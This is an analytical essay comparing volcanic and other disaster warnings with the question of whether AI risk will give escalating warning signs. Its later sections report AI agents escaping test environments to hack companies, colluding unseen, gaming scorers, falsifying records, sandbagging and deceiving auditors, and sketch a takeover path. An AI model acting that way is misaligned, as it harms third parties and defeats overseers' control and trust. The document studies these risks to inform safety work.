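### What makes action cheap

An action with a low cost-loss ratio can still cost a lot in total. In the invented town, spending $20 million on an evacuation is worthwhile if it removes a 3% chance of losing $2 billion, but not if the chance is only 0.1%.

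People lose less by acting if they can reverse the action. Taiwan could have stopped inspecting flights from Wuhan the day after it started, but the people evacuated from Basse-Terre, in Guadeloupe, could not get their export trade back by going home. If the action is quick, people can also wait for better evidence and still have time to reach safety. The Guadeloupe evacuation was quick to carry out but slow to end, partly because scientists could not agree on when the danger had passed.

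People are also more likely to act if someone else pays. The US Air Force covered the cost of leaving Clark Air Base, but an Aeta farmer near Pinatubo had to give up a harvest. Public compensation can cover such losses and make households more willing to leave, though it does not make the evacuation cheaper for society. It also gives officials a reason to track what the evacuation costs. If evacuees bear most of the cost, an official who fears blame for any death has little reason to let them go home.

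## Which conditions explain success

Each of the six main cases had some of the four proposed conditions: clear ownership, precedent, escalating signals, and action that took little money or effort. Successful cases alone cannot show that these conditions caused the success, because the conditions may be just as common among failures.

Suppose a country issues 100 warnings and people act in time on 20 of them. Someone is clearly in charge in 18 of the 20 successes and in 72 of the 80 failures. The success rate is 20% with someone clearly in charge (18 out of 90) and 20% without (2 out of 10), so having someone in charge makes no difference, which we couldn't tell from the successes alone.

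Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from political science of the bias that comes from studying only successes. Scholars of fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore noticed that their governments all repressed labour, and many concluded that this helped the economies grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7% across the developing world, where more repression went with slightly slower growth. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies, argues that this bias should concern even researchers who do not want to generalise beyond their own cases.

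One partial remedy is to compare a success with a similar case that failed.

### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in Colombia. On the night of 13 November 1985, an eruption melted part of the ice. The resulting mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in Armero, a town 45 km east of the summit. Five weeks earlier, geologists had finished a hazard map that showed mudflows covering the whole town.

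The last major eruption had been in 1595. In 1845 a mudflow killed 1,000 people and crossed the site where Armero later stood, but nobody alive in 1985 remembered it. According to the National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, part of an American team's study of the disaster, a Colombian civil defence booklet published in 1985 described about a dozen hazards but did not mention volcanoes.

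Climbers on Ruiz began to report earthquakes and gas plumes in late 1984. John Tomblin, who had estimated the chance of an eruption in Guadeloupe in 1976, inspected the volcano for the United Nations in March 1985. He recommended seismographs, a risk map and an emergency plan. By August the new seismographs were recording 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. INGEOMINAS, the national geological institute, noted that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide.

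Officials remained sceptical until 11 September, when a steam explosion sent a flow of debris 27 km down a valley. INGEOMINAS then produced the map, with a report that put the chance of catastrophic mudflows in an eruption at 100%. Civil defence staff counted the people living along the rivers and sent volunteers to talk to them, but the volunteers knew little about mudflows. Members of Congress complained that these efforts might scare the public, though the American team found no evidence that the public had been scared.

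The times below come from the National Research Council's *The Warning Period* and *The November 13, 1985 Eruption and Subsequent Lahars* (both 1991). Accounts of the day differ, and the team could not confirm every alert.

| Time | Volcano and weather | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Steam explosion | INGEOMINAS's regional director recommends preparing to evacuate |
| 4 to 5 p.m. | Ash starts falling on Armero | The regional emergency committee meets and asks police to alert their stations |
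| About 6 p.m. | Ash later stops, by some accounts | A priest reassures people at mass; radio announcers reportedly tell them to stay indoors |
| 7 to 7:30 p.m. | A severe storm begins, with power cuts | The regional Red Cross reportedly orders an evacuation through its Armero office |
| 9:09 p.m. | The main eruption begins | None reported in Armero |
| 9:45 p.m. | Mudflows are descending | The regional civil defence director tries to radio an evacuation order to Armero but cannot get through |
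| 10:30 p.m. | Mud destroys part of Chinchiná, west of the volcano | Radio operators in other towns urge Armero to evacuate |
| About 11 p.m. | Water, then hot mud, reaches Armero | Many residents are asleep |

Local officials had up to an hour and three-quarters after the eruption to raise the alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. Some families escaped because friends or relatives, probably in a town upstream, telephoned them. The mud travelled at about 40 km/h, but the mayor reportedly thought it would move slowly and leave plenty of time. It swept him away while he was saying over his radio that he did not think there was much danger.

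Officials in Armero failed to act on the warning, and most residents received none that they could have acted on. According to the National Research Council's account, officials in the regional capital had a usable warning by late afternoon and seem to have passed it to offices in Armero, but the team found no report of a systematic effort to tell the public. This helps explain the failed evacuation, which *Volcanic hazards and their mitigation*, a review of the decade's volcanic disasters, calls puzzling because the warnings had been sufficient.

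### Ruiz and Pinatubo compared

**Responsibility** for warnings was less clear at Ruiz than at Pinatubo. A regional committee gave advice and local officials were supposed to carry it out, but nobody had settled how the officials would warn the public. A meeting to discuss this was scheduled for 15 November, two days after the eruption. At Pinatubo, authority over evacuations was also divided, but one director controlled the alert level and officials had started basing their plans on it.

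Residents near both volcanoes remembered no **precedent**, although Ruiz's previous disaster was more recent than Pinatubo's. But the scientists at Pinatubo had the example of Ruiz. The video that alarmed officials in the Philippines was made in response to the Armero disaster, and Newhall writes that the American team sent to Pinatubo would not have been funded without the disasters at Ruiz and Mount St Helens. The two cases are therefore not independent, because the warning at Pinatubo succeeded partly because the one at Ruiz had failed.

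The signals at Ruiz were less consistent than at Pinatubo. Activity declined for three weeks after September, rose again in late October, and turned into continuous tremor on 10 November. Geologists who climbed to the summit on 12 November saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion. Pinatubo's first large explosion came in clear weather, three days before its main eruption. At Ruiz the gap was only six hours, and the main eruption came after dark.

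**Protective action** was probably easier at Ruiz, at least on the last night, when it meant a short walk uphill. Even a long evacuation looks worthwhile under the cost-loss rule. Suppose that leaving for three months cost 1% of the value of a life, as Marzocchi and Woo assumed for Vesuvius, and that mud from an eruption would kill half of those who stayed. Evacuation would then be justified if the chance of an eruption exceeded 2%. INGEOMINAS's figure of 25% was not a forecast for those three months, but even a fifth of that chance would have exceeded the threshold.

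The comparison suggests that ownership and clear signals matter, and that it is not enough for protective action to be easy. The two cases differed in both ownership and signals, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that people who write about such comparisons tend to assume that researchers pick cases systematically from a known population. But nobody has a complete list of volcanic warnings, and Ruiz is an obvious choice mainly because so many people died there.

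### The six cases against the four conditions

| Case | Clear ownership | Precedent | Escalating signals | Cheap action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo | Partly: one director set the alert, but several officials controlled evacuation | Not locally: scientists drew on other volcanoes | Yes | Partly: cheap for the Air Force, expensive for farmers |
| Haicheng | Partly: local committees could act but did not have to | Yes: earthquakes elsewhere in China in 1966 | Yes | Partly: going outside was easy, but staying out in the cold was not |
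| Bangladesh and Odisha | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: families risked losing livestock, and some had no shelter nearby |
| Simeulue | No: no agency was responsible | Yes | Partly: one earthquake, sometimes followed by a receding sea | Yes |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Partly: inspections began after a single online post | Yes at first, though later measures cost more |
| Y2K | Partly: clear in US agencies from 1998, weaker elsewhere | No | No: a known date instead | Disputed: good value for critical systems, doubtful for others |

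A table of successes can test whether a condition is necessary, because a single success without the condition shows that it is not. Ownership is not necessary, because Simeulue succeeded without it. Neither is precedent, because Y2K had none, and Pinatubo had none unless disasters in other countries count. Escalating signals are not necessary either, because Y2K had a fixed deadline instead. The case against signals is the weakest of the three because it depends mostly on Y2K, and people still dispute how much harm the Y2K repairs prevented.

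Having a protective action that was easy to take is the only condition that no case clearly lacked, but this is weak evidence that it is necessary. If one success in five happened without it, six successes picked at random would still all have it about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 26%). The reasoning may also be circular, because once people have taken an action, one can always say it was easy enough.

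No single condition is sufficient either. Canada had experienced SARS, yet its COVID-19 death rate was more than 1,000 times Taiwan's. When the 1991 cyclone approached Bangladesh, an organisation was in charge, people remembered the Bhola cyclone, and forecasters could track the storm, but at least 67,000 people died.

### Whether one condition can replace another

The conditions seem to be partly interchangeable, because several of them help with the same step of the warning chain. Precedent and escalating signals, for example, both make a threat easier to believe. Simeulue's islanders believed in the tsunami because of their grandmothers' stories, and engineers could believe in the Y2K bug because they had set a clock forward and watched a system fail. Around Pinatubo, the video and the explosions of 12 June helped make the threat believable, as memory did elsewhere.

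A precedent can also make a designated decision-maker unnecessary if it has taught everyone to decide for themselves. This worked on Simeulue because each family could reach safety without help. It would not have worked for closing Taiwan's borders, which households could not do themselves.

In all these cases, people needed the physical means to act on a warning. A family with no shelter nearby gained little from a better forecast or a stronger memory of the last cyclone.

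This account fits the six cases, but it was drawn from them, so they cannot be used to test it. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them.

### Other candidates

**Trust built beforehand** helped the scientists at Pinatubo work together. According to Newhall, the Philippine and American teams had cooperated at the Mayon volcano in 1984, and PHIVOLCS already had a strong relationship with civil defence. Residents were more suspicious, but most of them left. Trust helps only when the trusted person gives the right advice. In Armero, people may have trusted the priest and the radio announcers, whose advice was wrong.

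**A simple instruction** saved lives on Simeulue. The official brochure for Armero's region also contained the right advice for a mudflow, which was to leave the riverbanks and stay high in the hills. But it covered ash, gas, explosions and burning rock too, with different advice for different hazards. On the day, people heard advice to stay indoors, which suited falling ash but was the worst thing to do in a mudflow.

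**A visible first event** convinced sceptics at Pinatubo and drove some people outdoors at Haicheng. At Ruiz, the September explosion persuaded the government to prepare, but a second explosion on the last afternoon may have reassured people more than it alarmed them, because it resembled the first and the ash seemed to stop. The Red Cross told the regional committee that conditions had returned to normal. A first event seems to help most when someone has already explained that a larger one may follow.

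**A rehearsed place to go** was part of the response in Odisha and, less formally, on Simeulue. People also have to be able to stay there. For eruptions from 1986 to 2015, *Livelihoods, wellbeing and the risk to life during volcanic eruptions* found that 63% of deaths directly caused by volcanoes came after the first week of activity. More than 44% of those later deaths involved people who had gone back into a known danger zone, so people who had returned made up at least 28% of all the deaths (0.63 × 0.44). They went back because of poor conditions in shelters and the need to protect their livelihoods.

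### Luck and outcome bias

Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, attributes the deaths to "cumulative human error" rather than an improbable run of bad luck. Voight concludes that catastrophe was a calculated risk, because the government would not accept the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm and scientists could not promise a reliable warning at the last minute.

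This argument is convincing about the two months after September, when officials had time to agree on how to warn the town, but less so about the final evening. If the main eruption had come three days after the first explosion, as it did at Pinatubo, the meeting of 15 November would have taken place before the main eruption. The National Research Council doubts that people would have left their homes in darkness and rain for a vaguely explained reason, at least before anyone had seen the mudflows.

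Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Suppose eight towns each face a 25% chance of a deadly eruption, and four of them evacuate. On average, one volcano erupts in each group of four. People remember the evacuated town that was hit as a famous success and the unevacuated one as a famous disaster. The other three evacuations are recorded as false alarms, and hardly anyone studies the three towns that took the same risk as the disaster town but had no eruption.

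The prefect of Guadeloupe ordered an evacuation, but the major eruption he feared never came, and many islanders still believe the authorities exaggerated the risk. Colombian officials had at least as much reason to worry about Ruiz but did not evacuate Armero, and mudflows from the eruption destroyed the town. If the volcanoes had behaved the other way round, the prefect would probably be considered a hero, and few people outside Colombia would have heard of Armero.

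### What a better study would need

A better study would choose its warnings before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers could log every evacuation warning of a certain kind when officials issued it, note which conditions were present, and then record who acted. They could include false alarms, since people's responses to those can be measured too. By conventional statistical standards, they would need about 100 warnings with a given condition and 100 without it to distinguish a 60% response rate from a 40% one.

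*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) only partly answers the question of which conditions explain successful volcano warnings. It compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013.

| Alert level | Share of eruptions |
|---|---|
| Never raised | 39% |
| First raised after the eruption began | 39% |
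| Raised, then lowered too soon | 3% |
| Raised beforehand, but not high enough | 14% |
| Raised beforehand to a suitable level | 5% |

If the last two rows count as reasonably accurate, 19% of the eruptions had reasonably accurate alerts, or about 30% of the larger ones. Pinatubo's warnings were therefore far from typical. But most of the eruptions were small, and many of the missed ones may have threatened nobody. Alerts were more accurate at volcanoes with moderately good monitoring and at those with more people living nearby, patterns that could not have been found by studying only famous successes.

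Winson and colleagues also found that no eruption followed 33% of alerts. The true share is probably higher, because they left out volcanoes that did not erupt during the study period. They recorded scientists' announcements but did not track whether anyone evacuated.

For their tornado survey, Trainor and colleagues chose counties because they had received warnings, whether or not a tornado had struck, and asked people what they had done. But they tested the effect of false alarms, not the four conditions. Nobody seems to have tested those conditions on a sample of evacuation warnings chosen in advance.

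## Whether AI risk will give escalating warning signs

Pinatubo became more threatening in early June 1991, and its first explosions persuaded most of the remaining doubters before the main eruption. Many people who worry about advanced AI hope for a similar "warning shot", a limited but alarming incident that reveals a larger danger in time to act.

The hope that AI warning signs will lead to timely action depends on five premises: weaker AI systems fail in the same ways as dangerous ones and do so earlier, and people can see the failures, interpret them correctly, have enough time to respond, and change what they do. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of holding for a given incident, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). With three independent incidents, the chance that at least one would meet all five rises to 70%. But if a premise is false for every incident,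 for example because dangerous systems hide their failures, more incidents will not help.

The warning signs may also depend on the kind of risk. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, such as by designing a pathogen. In an accident, a system causes harm that nobody intended, through an error or a fault in its surroundings. In a loss of control, a system pursues goals its developers did not want, and they cannot stop it.

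### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents were responsible, not the one or two first suspected. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

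Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents already had a way to get the answers to their hacking test. She had assumed that they wanted the answers. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool it. Some agents gave up their chance of passing to help the others, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

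OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own test records. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, a Claude model had to break into a target computer and retrieve secret text. The model was told there was no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet.

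In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into an outside system but stopped after identifying it as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually did not stop, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

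Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported one in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported three more break-ins in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Whether weaker systems fail first

The first premise is more plausible if AI improves gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, because so many people have reason to try. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast, but it would leave several years in which weaker systems could cause recognisable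 trouble.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, expects a more abrupt change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he compared AI that improves AI to the first nuclear reactor, where a small addition to the pile turned a reaction that died out into one that kept growing. He also pointed to human evolution, in which a brain only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's made an enormous difference to what the species could do. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies deliberately pursue useful abilities at every stage and so should find the intermediate steps.

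Gradual progress in ability gives warning only if weak systems fail for the same reason as strong ones. There is now some experimental evidence that this can happen. AI models often learn to cheat when a training task contains a loophole, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. The company then put this model and its ordinary ones through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did.

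Cheating on a training task may therefore be an early sign of something much worse. A known mechanism connects the two, much as rising magma connects small earthquakes to an eruption. Anthropic had also published milder examples of the behaviour in its 2026 incidents. One model had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business, and another had searched for users' credentials without permission.

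But some failures may require abilities that weaker systems do not have. A model that cannot secretly keep a copy of itself running provides little evidence of how a model with that ability would behave. Experience with the weaker model might even mislead developers if they conclude that a safeguard works when it has worked only against a model with limited abilities.

### Whether people can see the failures

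An AI system, unlike a volcano, might behave differently because someone is watching it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this problem the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system whose goals conflict with its developers' has a reason to cooperate while they can still retrain it or switch it off, and to stop cooperating once it is too strong for them to do so. Its behaviour would then look better and better until it became dangerous. The fall in sulfur dioxide shortly before Pinatubo erupted could similarly have been misread as a sign that the danger was decreasing.

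People who expect warning signs usually reply that a system could hide them only if it were good at deception from the first time it had a reason to deceive. Early attempts seem more likely to be clumsy, and people would probably notice some of them. Recent models fit this expectation fairly well. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 gave auditors false measurements and deliberately did badly to avoid losing abilities, though it was deceptive less often than an earlier model.

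*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), by the safety research organisation Apollo, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without being prompted, about how its actions during training would affect later versions of itself. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

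This finding supports both sides. Researchers noticed the reasoning early, when it seemed well-intentioned, because the model wrote it down. But the model was also taking its own training into account when deciding how to behave, which is part of what Bostrom's argument requires. If later models did this without writing it down, researchers would lose this warning sign as the danger grew.

Tests are already hard to interpret because models often suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI found that after some training, models reasoned so elaborately about what a test might reward that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were being tested. A model could also guess correctly that it was in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the right answer was to follow dangerous instructions. Test results can therefore make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is.

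Training can also stop a model's visible misbehavior without removing the cause. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a test that recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it 150 times on each model. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They may have become more careful, or they may behave better only in situations that resemble the test.

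Anthropic has one good piece of evidence that the improvement is deeper. It calls the main fault in the Mythos 5 incident biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. This had become less common in its newest models before Anthropic began tracking it closely, so developers cannot have been training the models to do well on that measure. Anthropic also found that adding training tasks that reward the model for accepting failure reduced biased reasoning in general. However, these results concern models that make excuses for reckless actions, and a model that was deliberately hiding its goals might respond to training quite differently.

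### What the tests missed

Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. One reason is that the failure was rare in ordinary testing. The company's first disclosure covered three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a thousand randomly chosen runs have only about a 4% chance of including such a failure.

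The failure was rare because it arose in rare circumstances: an open connection, instructions that there was none and, in some cases, a task with no legitimate solution. When Anthropic recreated similar circumstances, Mythos 5 failed most of the time. Running more tests would therefore not have been the best remedy, since the tests would have detected the failure reliably if anyone had thought of the right situation beforehand.

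Some signals that Anthropic could have counted would have been misleading. Late in training, mild biased reasoning appeared in 2.0% of Mythos 5's episodes, the lowest rate among the five models compared, yet Mythos 5 turned out to be the most reckless. Ranking the models by this rate would have wrongly identified it as the safest, although the comparison is rough because the models trained on different tasks.

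A narrower signal might have worked better. In about 0.65% of episodes of certain computer tasks early in its training, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. The rate was 0.21% or lower in every other model measured, though Anthropic measured those only late in training. Anthropic found this pattern after the break-ins, just as seismologists found Pinatubo's deep earthquakes in their records after the eruption.

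There were signs of escalation in 2026, but not in every measure. Cotra recalls that six months before the Hugging Face attack, a typical case of reward hacking involved one agent altering a test to make it pass. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together. But in Anthropic's models, attempts to break out of a test environment fell from 70% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to none for the newer Mythos 5.1. As with the earthquakes at Pinatubo, a change in the type of event may matter more than a change in the number.

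Part of the apparent escalation came from people looking harder. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed a set of records. The cluster of disclosures that summer is therefore weaker evidence of how fast the danger was growing than the dates suggest. Reports of strange well water and animal behavior before the Haicheng earthquake had the same weakness.

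### Whether people understand what they see

An incident becomes a warning shot only if people conclude that it reveals a larger danger, and experts may disagree about that. On 30 July Anthropic described break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. The company had unusually good access to the facts, yet within six weeks it decided that this description was too generous. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

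OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) disagrees. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, he argues that OpenAI had not restricted its agents properly, that the agents followed a logical route to an outside server, and that commentators repeated the industry's exaggerated claims about how powerful its products are.

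Higgins is partly right about containment. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if its partner had sealed the test environments. Poor containment explains OpenAI's case less well, because its agents escaped from a sealed environment through a flaw nobody knew about. It also doesn't explain why agents meant to work separately organised themselves into teams. Even if a company exaggerates the power of its products, it may still have lost control of them for a week.

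*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* is a forum discussion about what might settle such arguments. One contributor suggests that the incident would have to show impressive technical skill and an attempt to subvert security that only misaligned goals could explain. The Hugging Face attack clearly meets the first requirement. It only partly meets the second, because the agents were trying to pass a test and a sceptic can attribute the attack to excessive zeal for that task.

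In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky doubted that events alone would ever produce agreement. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two people who had been told to ignore it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to react, and that no event in AI will do the same. For people near Pinatubo, an official alert level served that purpose.

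Preparation can make a warning easier to understand. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attributes its author's immediate alarm at ChatGPT to years spent thinking about what such a system would mean, and argues that earlier warning shots failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening. The contrast between Armero and Pinatubo supports the case for preparation, since many people at Pinatubo had already seen a video of what might follow. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes the same case more hopefully, arguing that warning shots now look likelier than early writers on AI safety assumed, but that hardly anyone is planning for them.

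Outside investigators can also help people agree on the facts. METR wants to be able to rerun the models involved in an incident, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has since given METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

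### How much time remains

Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and fears it may be the last clear one. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company, where they might recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. She thought this could plausibly end with AI controlling the company and then much more.

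The halfway estimate is an impression that depends on how one weighs the number of agents, their cooperation and their dishonesty, and there is no completed takeover to compare them with. The agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from human investigators. Cotra regards this as the worrying part, because the same abilities could have served a different aim.

Lead time also shrinks as progress speeds up. If an incident occurs when systems are two years from being dangerous and the pace then doubles, as METR estimates it has on some tasks at Anthropic, only one year is left. Delays in detection and disclosure shorten it further. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents took over a German website in May and that OpenAI officials knew weeks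 before the public did.

### Whether people change what they do

The companies responded to the break-ins. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It built a monitor that stops a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside testers must now confirm that the environment is sealed, that the task can be solved, and that the instructions make clear what is off limits. Anthropic also said the industry should, as soon as possible, adopt a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development.

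These steps were easy compared with slowing down, and they mostly dealt with the failure that had just occurred. But Anthropic had also acted on weaker signs before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

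In an earlier decision, Anthropic did not act on a warning sign. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so it was too weak to be convincing. Employees also found that version much more pleasant to use, so acting on the warning would have made the product worse. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

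Governments did less. On 23 July members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, which LaCasse (2026) attributes mainly to the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). By the end of the month Everett and Gold (2026) reported that the talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 29 September technology executives signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable agreement on safeguards at the White House (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*).

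The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 gives optimists a good example of a shock achieving what forecasts had not. Americans already knew about Soviet science, but *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that the launch made them grasp what it meant, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The shock made the United States compete harder, though, and an AI incident that impressed governments could make them do the same.

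*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a sceptical analysis, sets eight tests for whether an incident would lead to effective restraint. The incident must be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected. A suitable policy must be ready, people must attribute the incident to AI, and it must turn them against further development. The analysis finds that many military uses of AI fail this last test, because a government that sees AI win battles will want more of it. Cyberattacks may lead mainly to spending on AI for defence, and people may get used to them if they increase gradually.

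The authors want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI, so they count as failures some responses that others would call adequate. If a warning only has to lead to protective action, the 2026 break-ins partly worked as warnings, since companies changed how they test and monitor models before anyone reported a catastrophe. It is unknown whether these changes reduced the larger danger.

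### Warning signs for misuse, accidents and loss of control

The qualities that make a precursor useful differ between the three kinds of risk. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | Lead time | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Fair for hacking, doubtful for biology | Low: many people could do harm, but few try | Possibly very short | Poor if attackers use models that nobody monitors |
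| Accidents | High for common faults, low for rare ones | Low: most small faults stay small | Often long | Good if companies share reports |
| Loss of control | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps months | Fair now, but could get worse |

Researchers can compare volcanoes that erupted with those that did not, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping control, so nobody can calculate how often cheating or deception comes before one. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent exceeded its limits and how much it deceived people. These grades can show whether incidents are becoming more serious, but not how close they are to a catastrophe.

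Optimists about warning signs have their strongest case with accidents. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses will occur about 100 times in a million, and most of those accidents will do little damage. Anthropic's break-ins began as accidents of this kind, with a connection left open by mistake, and then revealed behaviour also relevant to loss of control.

The misuse of AI for hacking has already given smaller warnings. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* mentions a 2025 hacking operation in which an AI agent did most of the work, and a later breach of nine Mexican government agencies. Investigators could tell AI was involved in the Mexican breach from how fast the attackers' code changed.

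Biological risks are less likely to produce escalating warning signs, because an outbreak of a pathogen that spreads does not stay small. Even after a pandemic, people might never learn that AI had helped cause it, since scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. A foiled attempt could serve as a warning, but only if someone detected it and made it public.

Developers therefore depend on testing what their models can do before anyone misuses them. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If one model falls well short of the threshold and the next is well past it, accurate tests can still prevent the second model's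 release if the company acts on them. But governments and hospitals would have almost no time to prepare for similar models from developers who do not test.

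## Whether ownership, precedent and cheap action could hold for AI

One director controlled the alert level at Pinatubo, but nobody has a similar role for advanced AI. For most models, only executives of the company that built them can order a halt.

### Who could order a halt

The leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A developer can rewrite its own framework. The table compares these frameworks with the main laws and declarations.

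| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Explicit power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | In use, mostly on the companies' own terms | The company |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None outside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | None outside the company |
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement scheduled from August 2026 | The European Commission, within the EU market |
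| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November 2026, not binding | None outside the company |
| California's new proposals | Recommended on 18 November 2026, not law | The state, in an emergency |

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The companies design their safety practices and the state checks their claims. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the companies have much of the technical expertise, and that the law should produce evidence for better rules later. California can fine a company that does not follow its framework, but it cannot order the company to switch off a model. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

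The European Commission has the strongest formal power. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. But this power covers models offered in Europe. It does not clearly cover a model that an American company uses only internally, where the company may already be using it to help build the next one.

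Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

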